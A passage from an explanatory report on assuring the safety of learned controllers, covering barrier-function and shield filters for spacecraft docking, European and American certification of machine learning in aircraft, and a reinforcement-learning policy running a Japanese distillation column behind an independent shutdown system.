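At a distance of 10 metres and a speed of 0.8 m/s, h is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. With α = 0.1 per second, the spacecraft must brake at 0.05 − 0.0225 = 0.0275 m/s² or more. If the policy commands acceleration or no thrust, the filter brakes at 0.0275 m/s² instead. If the policy is already braking at 0.04 m/s², the filter changes nothing.

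At h = 0 the condition requires full braking, which the thrusters can always deliver. A permitted command therefore exists everywhere in the set, so the set is invariant whatever the policy outputs.

The value of α determines how early the filter acts. For a craft coasting at 0.8 m/s, the filter starts to brake at 14.4 metres if α is 0.1, and at 7.2 metres if α is 1. A design that switches to a backup could wait until 6.4 metres, the stopping distance, but would then have to brake as hard as possible.

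With this h, the deputy never touches the chief, because h never reaches zero and so neither does r. Starting from the state above, the deputy is still at least 9 millimetres away after a minute, whichever policy controls it. The laboratory's speed limit avoids this problem by allowing 0.2 m/s at zero distance.

A real craft moves in three dimensions and has several limits, each with its own barrier function. At every time step, the filter solves

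minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh_i/dt ≥ −αh_i for every limit i, with u within the thrusters' range

Thrust enters a spacecraft's equations of motion linearly, so each condition is linear in u, and standard solvers handle such problems quickly.

Dunlap and colleagues compared two filters of this kind with two that switch to a backup controller, testing all four on an aggressive linear-quadratic regulator that ignored the limits, not on a learned policy. One switching filter chattered, flipping rapidly between the regulator and the backup. The optimising filters intervened earlier and more smoothly, and kept the craft from touching the edge of the safe set. With an explicit formula for h, an optimising filter took 3.25 times as long to compute as the simplest switching filter. Without a formula, a filter can simulate the backup controller a few seconds ahead and check the limits along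 its path, which took about 13 times as long. The backup here steers the deputy into an elliptical orbit around the chief, where it can stay without using fuel.

### Shields for rules about sequences

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of events, which a smooth function like h describes badly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) handles such rules with a shield, a filter for plants with a finite number of states and actions. Its example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out and, when the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

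They write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language in which G means "always" and X means "one step later". The rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In words, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that.

A program then treats control as a game in which the controller chooses the valve position and an opponent chooses any flow within the stated ranges. The program finds every state from which the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever flow the opponent chooses. These winning states are the discrete version of an invariant set, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of them.

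The thresholds are easy to check by hand. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before it may close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 litres before it may reopen, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. A policy based only on the current level might open the valve at 97 litres. The tank would not have overflowed yet, but an overflow might already be unavoidable.

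Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available, and that it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. Both results depend on the model. If the inlet ever delivered 3 litres per second, the game would count as won from then on, and the shield would no longer guarantee anything.

A shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or correct the policy's choice afterwards. A shield that corrects choices has to stay on after training, because the policy may still choose unsafe actions. Penalising those choices during training doesn't guarantee that the policy stops making them, and without a penalty, training doesn't discourage them.

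### Do policies come to depend on the filter?

When a policy is trained with a filter, its mistakes may never affect the outcome or the reward. Near the edge of the safe set, the filter brakes at the same rate whether the policy commands full acceleration or none, and the policy earns the same reward. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether this makes policies depend on the filter. They trained 880 policies on a pendulum and on docking in two and three dimensions, using two learning algorithms, four kinds of filter and ten random seeds per configuration. They then ran each trained policy 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

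The table shows results for two-dimensional docking with a barrier filter and the learning algorithm PPO. The last column is the share of all time steps in which the unfiltered craft broke a speed limit.

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Time over a limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 61% | 37% | 44% |
| No filter, penalty for speeding | 68% | 69% | 0.2% |
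| Filter, no penalty | 96% | 23% | 92% |
| Filter, penalty for each intervention | 93% | 80% | 39% |
| Filter, policy learns from the corrected action | 0% | 0% | 99% |

The policies trained with a filter and no penalty docked most often while the filter was on. With the filter off, they were speeding almost all the time, and fewer than a quarter docked. Penalising interventions during training restored most of the docking ability but much less of the safety. The safest policies were trained without a filter and penalised for speeding.

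However, a policy lost at least 0.1 points for each step over the speed limit and only 0.001 for each intervention. The policies penalized for interventions still triggered about 200 of them per flight, losing 0.2 points, compared with the 1 point they received for docking. A larger intervention penalty might have made them less dependent on the filter, but Hamilton and colleagues leave that question to future work.

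The policies' dependence on the filter also varied with the kind of filter. With a switching filter that used an explicit safe set and the same small penalty, 88 per cent of flights docked with the filter and 89 per cent without it, and speeding was rare. The researchers suggest that a switching filter is better for training because it intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the policy explore more. On the pendulum, nearly all the policies balanced equally well with and without the filter, which rarely had to intervene. The second algorithm, SAC, seldom learned to dock at all, so its docking results are weak evidence about dependence.

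Two details weaken the safety claims for the filter itself. In this study the speed limit at 20 metres, where the docking region begins, is 0.24 m/s, but any speed above 0.2 m/s inside that region counts as a crash, so a craft can stay within the filter's limit throughout and still crash. The scores also suggest that the barrier filter didn't enforce the limit exactly. The policies trained with it and no penalty averaged −18.8 points with the filter on, even though 96 per cent of flights docked. The filter's interventions account for only 0.3 points of that. The rest seems to come from around 200 steps above the limit in an average flight of 327 steps. The excess was probably tiny, since a craft that follows the limit closely can drift slightly over it between one-second updates.

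*Learning When to Act* (2026) provides evidence in favour of training with a filter. It describes policies that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the filter and its penalty from training shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a quadrotor, so the policies needed to issue more frequent commands. It also made the quadrotor stray further from its target. The experiment didn't test the filter and the penalty separately, so it's unclear which of them had helped.

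A policy's dependence on the filter does no harm as long as the filter works. It matters when a designer counts the policy and the filter as two layers of protection, because a dependent policy adds very little protection of its own. Designers can check for dependence with the study's method, by flying the policy in simulation with the filter off and counting the violations. Another approach is to build the limits into the training objective, as *SCoCaT* (2026) does for docking with constrained reinforcement learning. This may produce a safer policy, but without a filter or a separate proof, it doesn't guarantee that any particular flight will stay within the limits.

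### Tests on hardware

The proofs assume that the filter knows the true state and that the craft moves as the equations predict. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) tested both assumptions by flying quadrotors in a cage as stand-ins for spacecraft. The task was to fly around the chief and inspect it, not to dock. One of the barrier functions was √(2ar) − v, which expresses the same stopping-distance rule as the worked example, with r measured from the point of contact.

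In one experiment, a controller deliberately steered towards the chief. When the filter received simulated positions, it held the simulated craft at the required 10 metres, but the quadrotor following that path strayed inside the boundary. When the filter received the quadrotor's measured position instead, both the simulated craft and the quadrotor crossed the boundary and then settled close to it. The barrier condition helps with recovery because it requires dh/dt to be positive once h is negative, which pushes the craft back out. Dunlap and colleagues conclude that the system is robust to disturbances and that minor improvements would make it safe in every case. The result is encouraging, but the filter did not always keep the craft outside the boundary.

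The learned policy also behaved differently with real measurements. Noise made its thrust commands chatter, and its path drifted towards the wall of the cage. The spacecraft filter had no information about the wall, but a second filter, built for the quadrotor's own dynamics, prevented the collision.

A filter can allow for such errors in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) presents a filter that accounts for disturbance torques on a rotating spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues report that, on a test platform at Georgia Tech, it kept a simulated sensor from pointing into a forbidden cone while people supplied the unverified commands with a joystick.

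Computing speed looks like a smaller problem. On commercial and radiation-tolerant spacecraft processors, the trained networks and most of the filter configurations took less than 2 milliseconds per update even in their slowest runs, easily fast enough for ten updates per second. The tests didn't cover radiation-hardened processors, which survive longest in space but are usually the slowest. The programme has tested its methods in simulations and laboratories but not in orbit.

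### Where the guarantee can fail

The hardest step is finding a valid h. In the one-dimensional example it follows from the stopping distance, but a craft with many limits needs barrier functions that one command can satisfy together. Suppose the deputy must brake fully to avoid the chief while another craft is closing in from behind. Each barrier function may be valid alone, yet no single command satisfies both. The laboratory's prototype interface lets operators rank the limits, change their values and turn them off during a mission. A ranking determines which limit is relaxed in a conflict, but it doesn't remove the conflict, and changing a value changes the set that engineers had proved invariant. The programme can't express its cap on total fuel use as a barrier function, so it enforces that cap with a switching filter.

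The model's thruster strength also has to be accurate. Suppose the deputy is 10 metres from the chief and approaching at 1 m/s, on the edge of the safe set. With braking of 0.05 m/s², it stops just in time. If the thrusters are 20 per cent weaker than modelled, it hits the chief at 0.45 m/s. The recovery effect doesn't help, because it would require more than full braking. A designer can instead define h with the weaker braking of 0.04 m/s², which lowers the highest permitted speed at 10 metres to 0.89 m/s.

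Even with an accurate model, the thrusters may lack the force to enforce the chosen limit. Dunlap and colleagues derive how much they need when orbital motion works against the braking:

u_max ≥ (3n² + 2nν₁ + ν₁²)R + (2n + ν₁)ν₀

Here n is the chief's orbital rate, R the greatest distance considered, and ν₀ and ν₁ the constants 0.2 and 0.0041 in the speed limit. For R = 10 kilometres the right-hand side is 0.286, and the paper treats 1-newton thrusters as sufficient. But the right-hand side is an acceleration, and 1 newton accelerates the 12-kilogram craft at only 0.083 m/s². The condition therefore holds only out to about 2.9 kilometres, while the simulations start at 9.85. The printed argument doesn't prove that the set is invariant, though it may well be, because a separate cap of 10 m/s on each axis mostly keeps the craft well below the distance-dependent limit at long range.

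Thrusters can also fail completely, and then no filter can slow the craft. One of the laboratory's constraints covers this case by requiring that, if the deputy loses power, its natural motion must keep it clear of the chief for an extended period. This protects an inspection flight well, but a docking craft eventually has to fly a path that ends in contact.

Finally, a filter can prevent the policy from finishing its task. The proof for shields guarantees that some action is always permitted, but the permitted actions may never include the ones that lead to the goal. Hamilton and colleagues recorded what looks like such a case in three-dimensional docking, with a barrier filter that simulated a backup controller. Policies trained without a filter but with a penalty for speeding docked on 80 per cent of flights when flying alone and on only 3 per cent with this filter, which intervened at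 every step. Three groups of policies trained in different ways had identical average scores and flight times under the filter, so it was in effect flying the craft.

Proving that a craft eventually docks requires a different argument, closer to the stability proofs for the pendulum. Hobbs and colleagues describe work with Stanford researchers that directly verified one network for two-dimensional docking, proving that from anywhere in a bounded region around the chief, the craft always docks and never arrives too fast. They say the method is still limited to networks with few inputs and outputs and to fairly simple dynamics.

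## How Europe proposes to certify machine learning in aircraft

A learned controller can fly on a passenger aircraft only if a regulator accepts the evidence for its safety. For conventional software, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept compliance with DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011. This standard is the source of traceable code, one of the four guarantees an analytic controller can have. A neural network cannot provide this guarantee in the usual sense, so EASA is writing rules for a substitute.

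### From requirements to code and back

Under DO-178C, the amount of work required depends on how much harm a software failure could do. A safety assessment assigns the software a level from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) goes through the objectives for each level. At level D, developers write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and test the program against them. From level C upwards, they must also write low-level requirements, detailed enough to program from, and check the design and code against those.

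For the pendulum controller with a weak motor, a high-level requirement might be that the commanded torque never exceeds 0.5. The low-level requirement would be to compute −3θ − 2θ' and limit the result to ±0.5, which takes a few lines of code. Developers record links in both directions, so a reviewer can trace each requirement to its code and tests, and each line of code back to the requirement it implements.

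The tests come from the requirements, and structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests run. Suppose a programmer forgot to remove a line that switches the motor off whenever a debugging flag is set. No requirement mentions the flag, so no test sets it and the line never runs during testing. The coverage measurement reveals this, and the developers have to find the missing requirement or delete the line. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

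### What breaks with trained weights

If a trained network with one layer of 64 neurons replaces the formula, the code is a short loop of multiplications, additions and ReLUs, which a reviewer can easily trace to a description of the network. But no line of that code is specifically for holding the pendulum up. That behaviour depends on 257 trained numbers, and nobody can say which of them implement which requirement.

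Structural coverage also stops being informative. A single test runs every line of the loop, and if it turns some neurons on and leaves others off, it also covers both outcomes of the ReLU decision. One test can therefore satisfy even the level A criterion. Yet the network can contain up to 2,081 linear laws, and this test exercises only one. Counting neurons instead of lines hardly helps, because two tests at opposite extremes of the state space can together switch every neuron both on and off, which leaves up to 2,079 laws untested.

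When a data file, such as a configuration table, changes a program's behaviour, DO-178C requires the developer to verify all the resulting behaviour. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for large networks. It may be feasible for a small network that receives rounded inputs, because a computer can then run it on every possible input.

The training data also serves as part of the specification. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) describe a system that reads airport signs from a camera image, and they treat its datasets as high-level requirements. They specify three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for the camera's distance, height and sideways offset. They tag each image so that a reviewer can trace it to these categories. Even these coarse categories give 1,296 combinations, and a missing combination is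 a gap in both the specification and the testing.

### How far the old standard stretches

The 2022 analysis concludes that a network can meet every DO-178C objective at level D. It treats the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, from which programmers write the code. Nobody can trace or review those requirements, but the network can still comply because level D has no objectives for low-level requirements. The conclusion seems correct, but level D demands so little that a network can meet it without anyone knowing much about the network. The analysis excludes networks that keep learning in flight.

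The sign reader goes one level higher, with a level C version that can warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission. Two networks process each image. Different people developed them in different programming languages, using images from different flight simulators. A monitor blocks the output if the networks classify the sign differently or the boxes they draw around it overlap too little. This redundancy lets the developers treat each network as level D while claiming level C for the whole system.

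The argument depends on the two networks making different mistakes. If each misreads one sign in a thousand and the errors are independent, both misread the same sign about once in a million. If a tenth of the misreadings have a shared cause, such as a kind of glare that neither simulator reproduces, both misread the same sign about once in ten thousand. The monitor is also lenient, accepting two boxes whose shared area is only 32 per cent of their combined area. Dmitriev and colleagues chose this threshold to keep the system available over 95 per cent of the time.

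According to Christensen and colleagues, level C is still the highest level at which anyone has shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional development standards, and only for select applications. These are research demonstrations, not approvals. EASA might not accept the reasoning used for the sign reader. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA does not let applicants lower a network's level simply because it is one part of a larger system. An applicant would have to persuade the agency that redundancy is a better reason. The sign reader's developers left to future work the version for fully autonomous taxiing, which would need level A or B.

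### Learning assurance

EASA uses learning assurance as a substitute for traceable code. This is planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs as required on unseen inputs. Nobody can review the weights line by line, so the evidence comes from how developers produced them and how the model behaves.

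Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds another V, making a W. In the first V, developers define the model's requirements, prepare the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they implement the trained model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again there. Any conversion in between, such as a change of number format, must not degrade the model's behaviour.

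Everything in the W refers to an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the model is meant to work. For a flight controller, these might include ranges of speed, altitude, weight and wind, along with the failures it should tolerate. The datasets have to cover combinations of these conditions as well as the individual ranges, because a dataset can include every speed and every altitude but no slow flight at high altitude. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define the domain, and proposes a method.

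Developers must also give a quantifiable bound on how much worse the model might perform in service than in testing. The simplest kind of bound comes from counting failures. If a model passes N independent tests drawn from the conditions it will meet in service, then with 95 per cent confidence its failure probability is at most about

3/N

To support a claim of one failure in 100,000 uses, the model must therefore pass 300,000 tests without a failure. Regulators expect an airliner to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours, and showing that by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. EASA expects theoretical analysis as well as tests, but its research project on the problem left much to do. The summary in EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* notes that the concept papers identify several areas where workable methods still need research.

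EASA also requires evidence that the model is stable, which here means that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. Control engineers use the word differently, and a model can meet this objective without stabilising the closed loop. For example, the pendulum laws u = −3θ − 2θ' and u = 3θ + 2θ' are equally smooth, but the second makes the pendulum fall. Conventional tests of the whole system would have to detect this kind of failure.

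The last component is explainability. Engineers and investigators need enough information, including recordings from the flight, to work out why the model produced an output, while pilots need explanations they can use at the time. Explanations for pilots suit a system that recommends a route better than one that moves the elevator many times a second, since no pilot could read an explanation of each movement. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that where full insight into a model isn't achievable, EASA expects extra safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

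### The rules in December 2026

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal gives technical guidance on meeting the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It covers supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, where it looks for patterns without them, but it does not cover reinforcement learning.

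NPA 2025-07 also excludes systems that operate with little or no human intervention, which EASA (2026) classes as level 3. It covers level 1, where AI assists a person, and level 2, where AI cooperates with people and may act under their oversight. These levels are separate from the lettered software levels in DO-178C. A level 1 system could still contribute to a catastrophe if the crew relied on a wrong recommendation.

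The public comment period closed in March 2026, and Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that this proposal was due in 2026, but it had not appeared by September.

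On 3 June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, level 3 AI and symbolic AI to its guidance. It took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). A concept paper shows applicants what the agency is likely to expect, and EASA can refer to it in individual projects, but it is not a regulation.

The industry standard that would supply the detail is late. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing it together since 2019 as ARP6983 and ED-324. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, their joint committee reported about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

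The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning that ends before the model is deployed, and only when the safety assessment gives level C or lower. Reinforcement learning, including any flight controller trained with it, has to wait for a second issue, and EUROCAE's study of what covering it would require has a target date of June 2027.

### The American route

The FAA started from individual applications instead of a general framework. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". But the agency's 2024 AI roadmap keeps existing processes wherever they work and begins with low-risk functions. It also starts with "learned" AI, whose weights are frozen, rather than "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

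The main test case is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. It is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results to the FAA, and the two agreed on what evidence would show compliance. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Collins engineer Kyle Ford, who says the process took over a year and was meant to test the certification path.

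This is a precedent, but an easy one, because the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm that the developers can use to compute the right answer for any test. A controller trained by reinforcement learning usually has no such reference, since it was trained because nobody had a formula for the best action.

The FAA also wants evidence about the finished model rather than the process that produced it. It has described six characteristics that applicants should measure:

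- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how completely the data covers the valid inputs

These are easier to check than a development history. But they describe the model's outputs one at a time, so when the model is a controller, they have the same weakness as EASA's stability objective.

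### What a learned flight controller could satisfy

Suppose a developer trains a small network by reinforcement learning to fly an aircraft, freezes the weights and applies for approval. The table compares the network with the main objectives, leaving aside that no rule yet covers reinforcement learning.

| Objective | Can the controller meet it today? |
|---|---|
| Written requirements and a defined operational domain | Yes |
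| A fixed, recorded version of the model and its training | Yes |
| Same behaviour on the aircraft's computer as in training | Yes, within a stated rounding error |
| Small input changes cause small output changes | Yes, if the network is small enough to verify |
| Correct and representative data | Partly |
| A bound on performance in service | Only for conditions that match the simulator |
| Explanations for engineers and pilots | Partly |
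| Links from each requirement to the weights | No |
| Acceptance at level A or B | No |

Formal verification is more useful for learned controllers than for most other neural networks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that it becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, which rules it out for large modern networks. This is a serious problem for camera systems, but a flight controller that reads a dozen sensor values can use a far smaller network. Verifiers now routinely handle collision avoidance networks with 300 neurons each.

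The data objectives fit reinforcement learning badly, because the learner has no fixed dataset with correct answers. It generates its own data by acting in a simulator and learns from a reward instead. A reviewer would therefore have to examine the simulator and the reward, where mistakes can be subtle. Retraining causes a further problem, because old test flights may not represent the states that a new policy reaches.

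Primary flight controls are level A because their failure can destroy an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only networks trained by supervised learning before deployment, and none at level A or B. A reinforcement-learned controller for the primary flight controls fails both conditions. It might still fly as the untrusted part of a run-time assurance system built to ASTM F3269. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, also includes run-time assurance among its strategies for reducing risk and recommends new standards specific to AI.

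Another option is to use learning for less of the controller. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) compares a fully learned controller with a learned policy that adjusts the gains of a linear controller. The linear controller performed worse, but engineers could limit the adjustments so that every permitted set of gains has adequate stability margins, and then certify the controller much as they do now. According to the paper, this approach is incomplete because a nonlinear aircraft can be unstable at a flight condition where the linear checks pass.

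*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) limits the size of the learned command instead. A conventional controller treats the learned part as a disturbance, and a Lyapunov argument shows that the aircraft's state stays near its target if the learning error is small enough. With the pendulum, if a learned torque of at most 0.1 is added to −3θ − 2θ' and the rod starts upright and at rest, the small-angle equations imply that it never leans more than 3.2 degrees, whatever the weights are. The proof still holds after retraining because it uses only the limit on the learned torque.

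Developers cannot use these arguments if they give the policy complete freedom. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller that learned, without external constraints, to recover a Turkish jet trainer from dangerous attitudes. Experts from the aircraft's manufacturer judged its manoeuvres in simulation to be better than those of classical methods. Their opinion is useful evidence of performance, but it is not a bound on failures or a proof of stability.

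### Too heavy or too weak?

Some in the industry think regulators are making this harder than necessary. "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance," Ford told the panel Evans describes, arguing that a function's behaviour and effect on safety matter more than whether a network implements it. Another panellist, Jon Damush of the avionics company uAvionix, complained that certification can't keep pace while it depends on physical validation alone, and wanted more credit for simulation. Both work for companies that sell such systems. Ford's point is strongest for frozen networks used for low-risk tasks, like his own company's altitude adviser, whose bad answers a pilot can ignore.

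Cost is a more general objection. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and Collins, warn that satisfying separate European and American processes would probably make machine learning uneconomic in aircraft. Christensen and colleagues point out that machine learning developers retrain repeatedly, while aviation standards are built around a fixed sequence of documented phases. A small improvement to the weights can mean producing much of the evidence again. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby told the same panel that he would like periodic updates without full recertification, but there is no agreed way to do this yet.

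The opposite criticism is that a careful process can still produce an unsafe model. The FAA thinks ARP6983 focuses too much on development and too little on the model that ends up in the aircraft. The committee's presentation equates machine learning safety with performance at agreed error thresholds. That is too weak for a controller. The early collision avoidance networks did well in simulations, but Bak and Tran found collisions by analysing the closed loop. A rule for learned controllers would need to require closed-loop analysis explicitly.

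## A chemical plant run by reinforcement learning behind an independent shutdown system

Since 2022 a learned policy has directly controlled part of a Japanese chemical plant, and its developers have published no stability proof for it. Using such a policy is acceptable because a separate shutdown system can stop the process whatever the policy commands. The safety argument therefore depends mostly on that system and on how often the policy makes a shutdown necessary.

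### Two valves that operators set by hand

The policy runs a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker (the business belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022). The column separates butadiene, a flammable raw material for rubber, from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points.

Conventional controllers already ran most of the plant. The most common kind, PID, adds three terms, which are proportional to the error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The pendulum law −3θ − 2θ' has the first and third. Advanced process control uses a model of the plant to adjust these controllers' targets.

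Neither method could adequately control this column, according to Yokogawa (2022), the control-system manufacturer that supplied the policy. Rain or snow could cool the column suddenly. The operators also had to balance keeping the liquid level steady, which product quality depends on, against using as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam. They adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's Yokogawa-sponsored article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

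The policy replaced human operators, so the plant lost no stability proof by adopting it. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Control Global that his team deliberately kept PID and advanced process control wherever they already worked well.

The learning algorithm is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. "Factorial" means the policy picks a setting for each valve separately, so with ten valves and 11 settings per valve, it considers 110 individual settings instead of about 26 billion combinations. "Kernel" means the algorithm estimates how good an action is in a new state from similar states already encountered in training, without a neural network. "Dynamic policy programming" is a learning rule that penalises large changes to the policy between updates. This makes training steadier,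 but it doesn't prove that the column will be stable under the finished policy.

The policy sets the valve openings themselves. Many industrial AI systems only suggest targets, which a PID loop then pursues.

### Eighteen months of preparation

The project began in August 2020 and went through four stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column, and FKDPP learned a policy on it by trial and error.
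2. They checked the policy against past operating data, looking at whether its commands were stable and what it did when problems occurred. If they couldn't explain its behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations on the live plant and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
4. The policy took over the valves, within rule-based limits. Operators could stop it at any time and return to conventional operation.

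The second stage can't test the closed loop, because old records show how the column responded to the operators' settings, not the policy's. The third stage is better evidence, since the real column responded to the policy's choices. But the operators filtered out any choice they distrusted, so only the fourth stage tested the policy by itself.

That test ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports that nobody took over manually and no product fell outside specification. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the trial to ask whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, and they couldn't easily tell whether an unfamiliar move was good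 or bad.

### What the companies measured

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the policy in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that by then the policy had kept the liquid level stable through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C and had cut steam use by 40 per cent. That reduction is relative to the steam that operators had used to maintain the level, not to the whole plant's steam use. It also doesn't show that the policy would outperform a newly designed model-predictive controller.

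It is unclear whether the evidence shows that one model was robust to changes in the plant. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. According to Yokogawa's later case study, a new version, revised using data from the plant, started in April 2022 after scheduled maintenance. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but if they refer to the same one, the model that coped with the modified plant was the revised version rather than the one used before the shutdown.

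Sakura says the system has operated for more than four years without model-related problems. The current model keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target, and the plant's staff are working on a successor that they hope will keep it within 2 per cent. All these figures come from the companies, which have an interest in the technology's success.

Yokogawa has since moved to larger and more hazardous processes. In October 2025, Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* described several coordinated FKDPP policies at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The policies control the unit that uses an amine solution to remove acid gases, such as toxic hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. Engineers introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. IoT M2M Council's *Yokogawa implements agentic AI for Aramco*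 reports initial savings of 10 to 15 per cent in amine and steam and about 5 per cent in electricity, with a detailed evaluation still under way.

On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa (2026) began selling a version of its CENTUM production control system with AI control as a standard function. The policy runs inside the same field controller as the ordinary loops, and operators supervise it much like a PID loop, according to the machine-written summary in Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026). This makes a learned policy much easier to install, but it doesn't shorten the six months of human review that ENEOS Materials considered necessary.

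### Two control systems with different jobs

A hazardous plant normally has a production control system, which keeps the process running, and a safety instrumented system, which stops it. In a brochure, Yokogawa calls its safety controller the "last bastion" of safety. The safety system has its own sensors, logic and valves. If a pressure, temperature or level crosses a fixed limit, the system might shut off the heat and the feed and keep them off until someone restarts the process.

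The arrangement resembles the run-time assurance used on test aircraft, but the backup's task is easier because it can shut down a distillation column instead of having to keep an aircraft flying. The shutdown logic can also be simpler, since it may only need to compare a few measurements with fixed limits.

Two international standards govern this equipment. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. IEC (2026) issued the complete IEC 61511 series in June. Both standards deal with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a switch that stops the pump before a tank overflows provides functional safety, and engineers call its task a safety function. A thick tank wall also makes a plant safer, but it isn't functional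 safety because it doesn't respond to inputs.

The standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For functions that rarely have to act, the levels correspond to these average failure rates:

| Level | Average failures when called on |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | One in 10 to one in 100 |
| SIL 2 | One in 100 to one in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | One in 1,000 to one in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | One in 10,000 to one in 100,000 |

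Each level also sets requirements for how engineers design and check the function.

A plant usually relies on several layers of protection. If the production controller lets the pressure rise, an alarm prompts an operator to act. If that fails, the safety system shuts the process down, and if that fails too, a relief valve opens. Sakura said the key principle was that the AI model was never the only safety barrier.

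But the layers need to be separate. Some of the protections that remained active at Yokkaichi were interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and Yokogawa lists interlocks among CENTUM's functions. A fault in CENTUM could disable both the policy's connection to the valves and those interlocks. For this reason, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction credited to a protection layer inside an ordinary production control system to a factor of ten. Staff say the plant also has safety instrumentation, but the companies' accounts of the project don't give its integrity level.

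### One dangerous event in 10,000 years

Suppose the production controller lets the column reach a dangerous state once in ten years. Engineers call this a demand on the safety system. Suppose also that the shutdown fails once in a thousand demands, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. With no other layers, the rate of dangerous events is

0.1 per year × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year

or one in 10,000 years.

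The 0.001 comes from failure data and a testing schedule. A shutdown valve can stick open without anyone noticing until the next test. If it fails in this way at a rate λ, and technicians test it at intervals of T, the average probability that it is stuck when needed is about

λT/2

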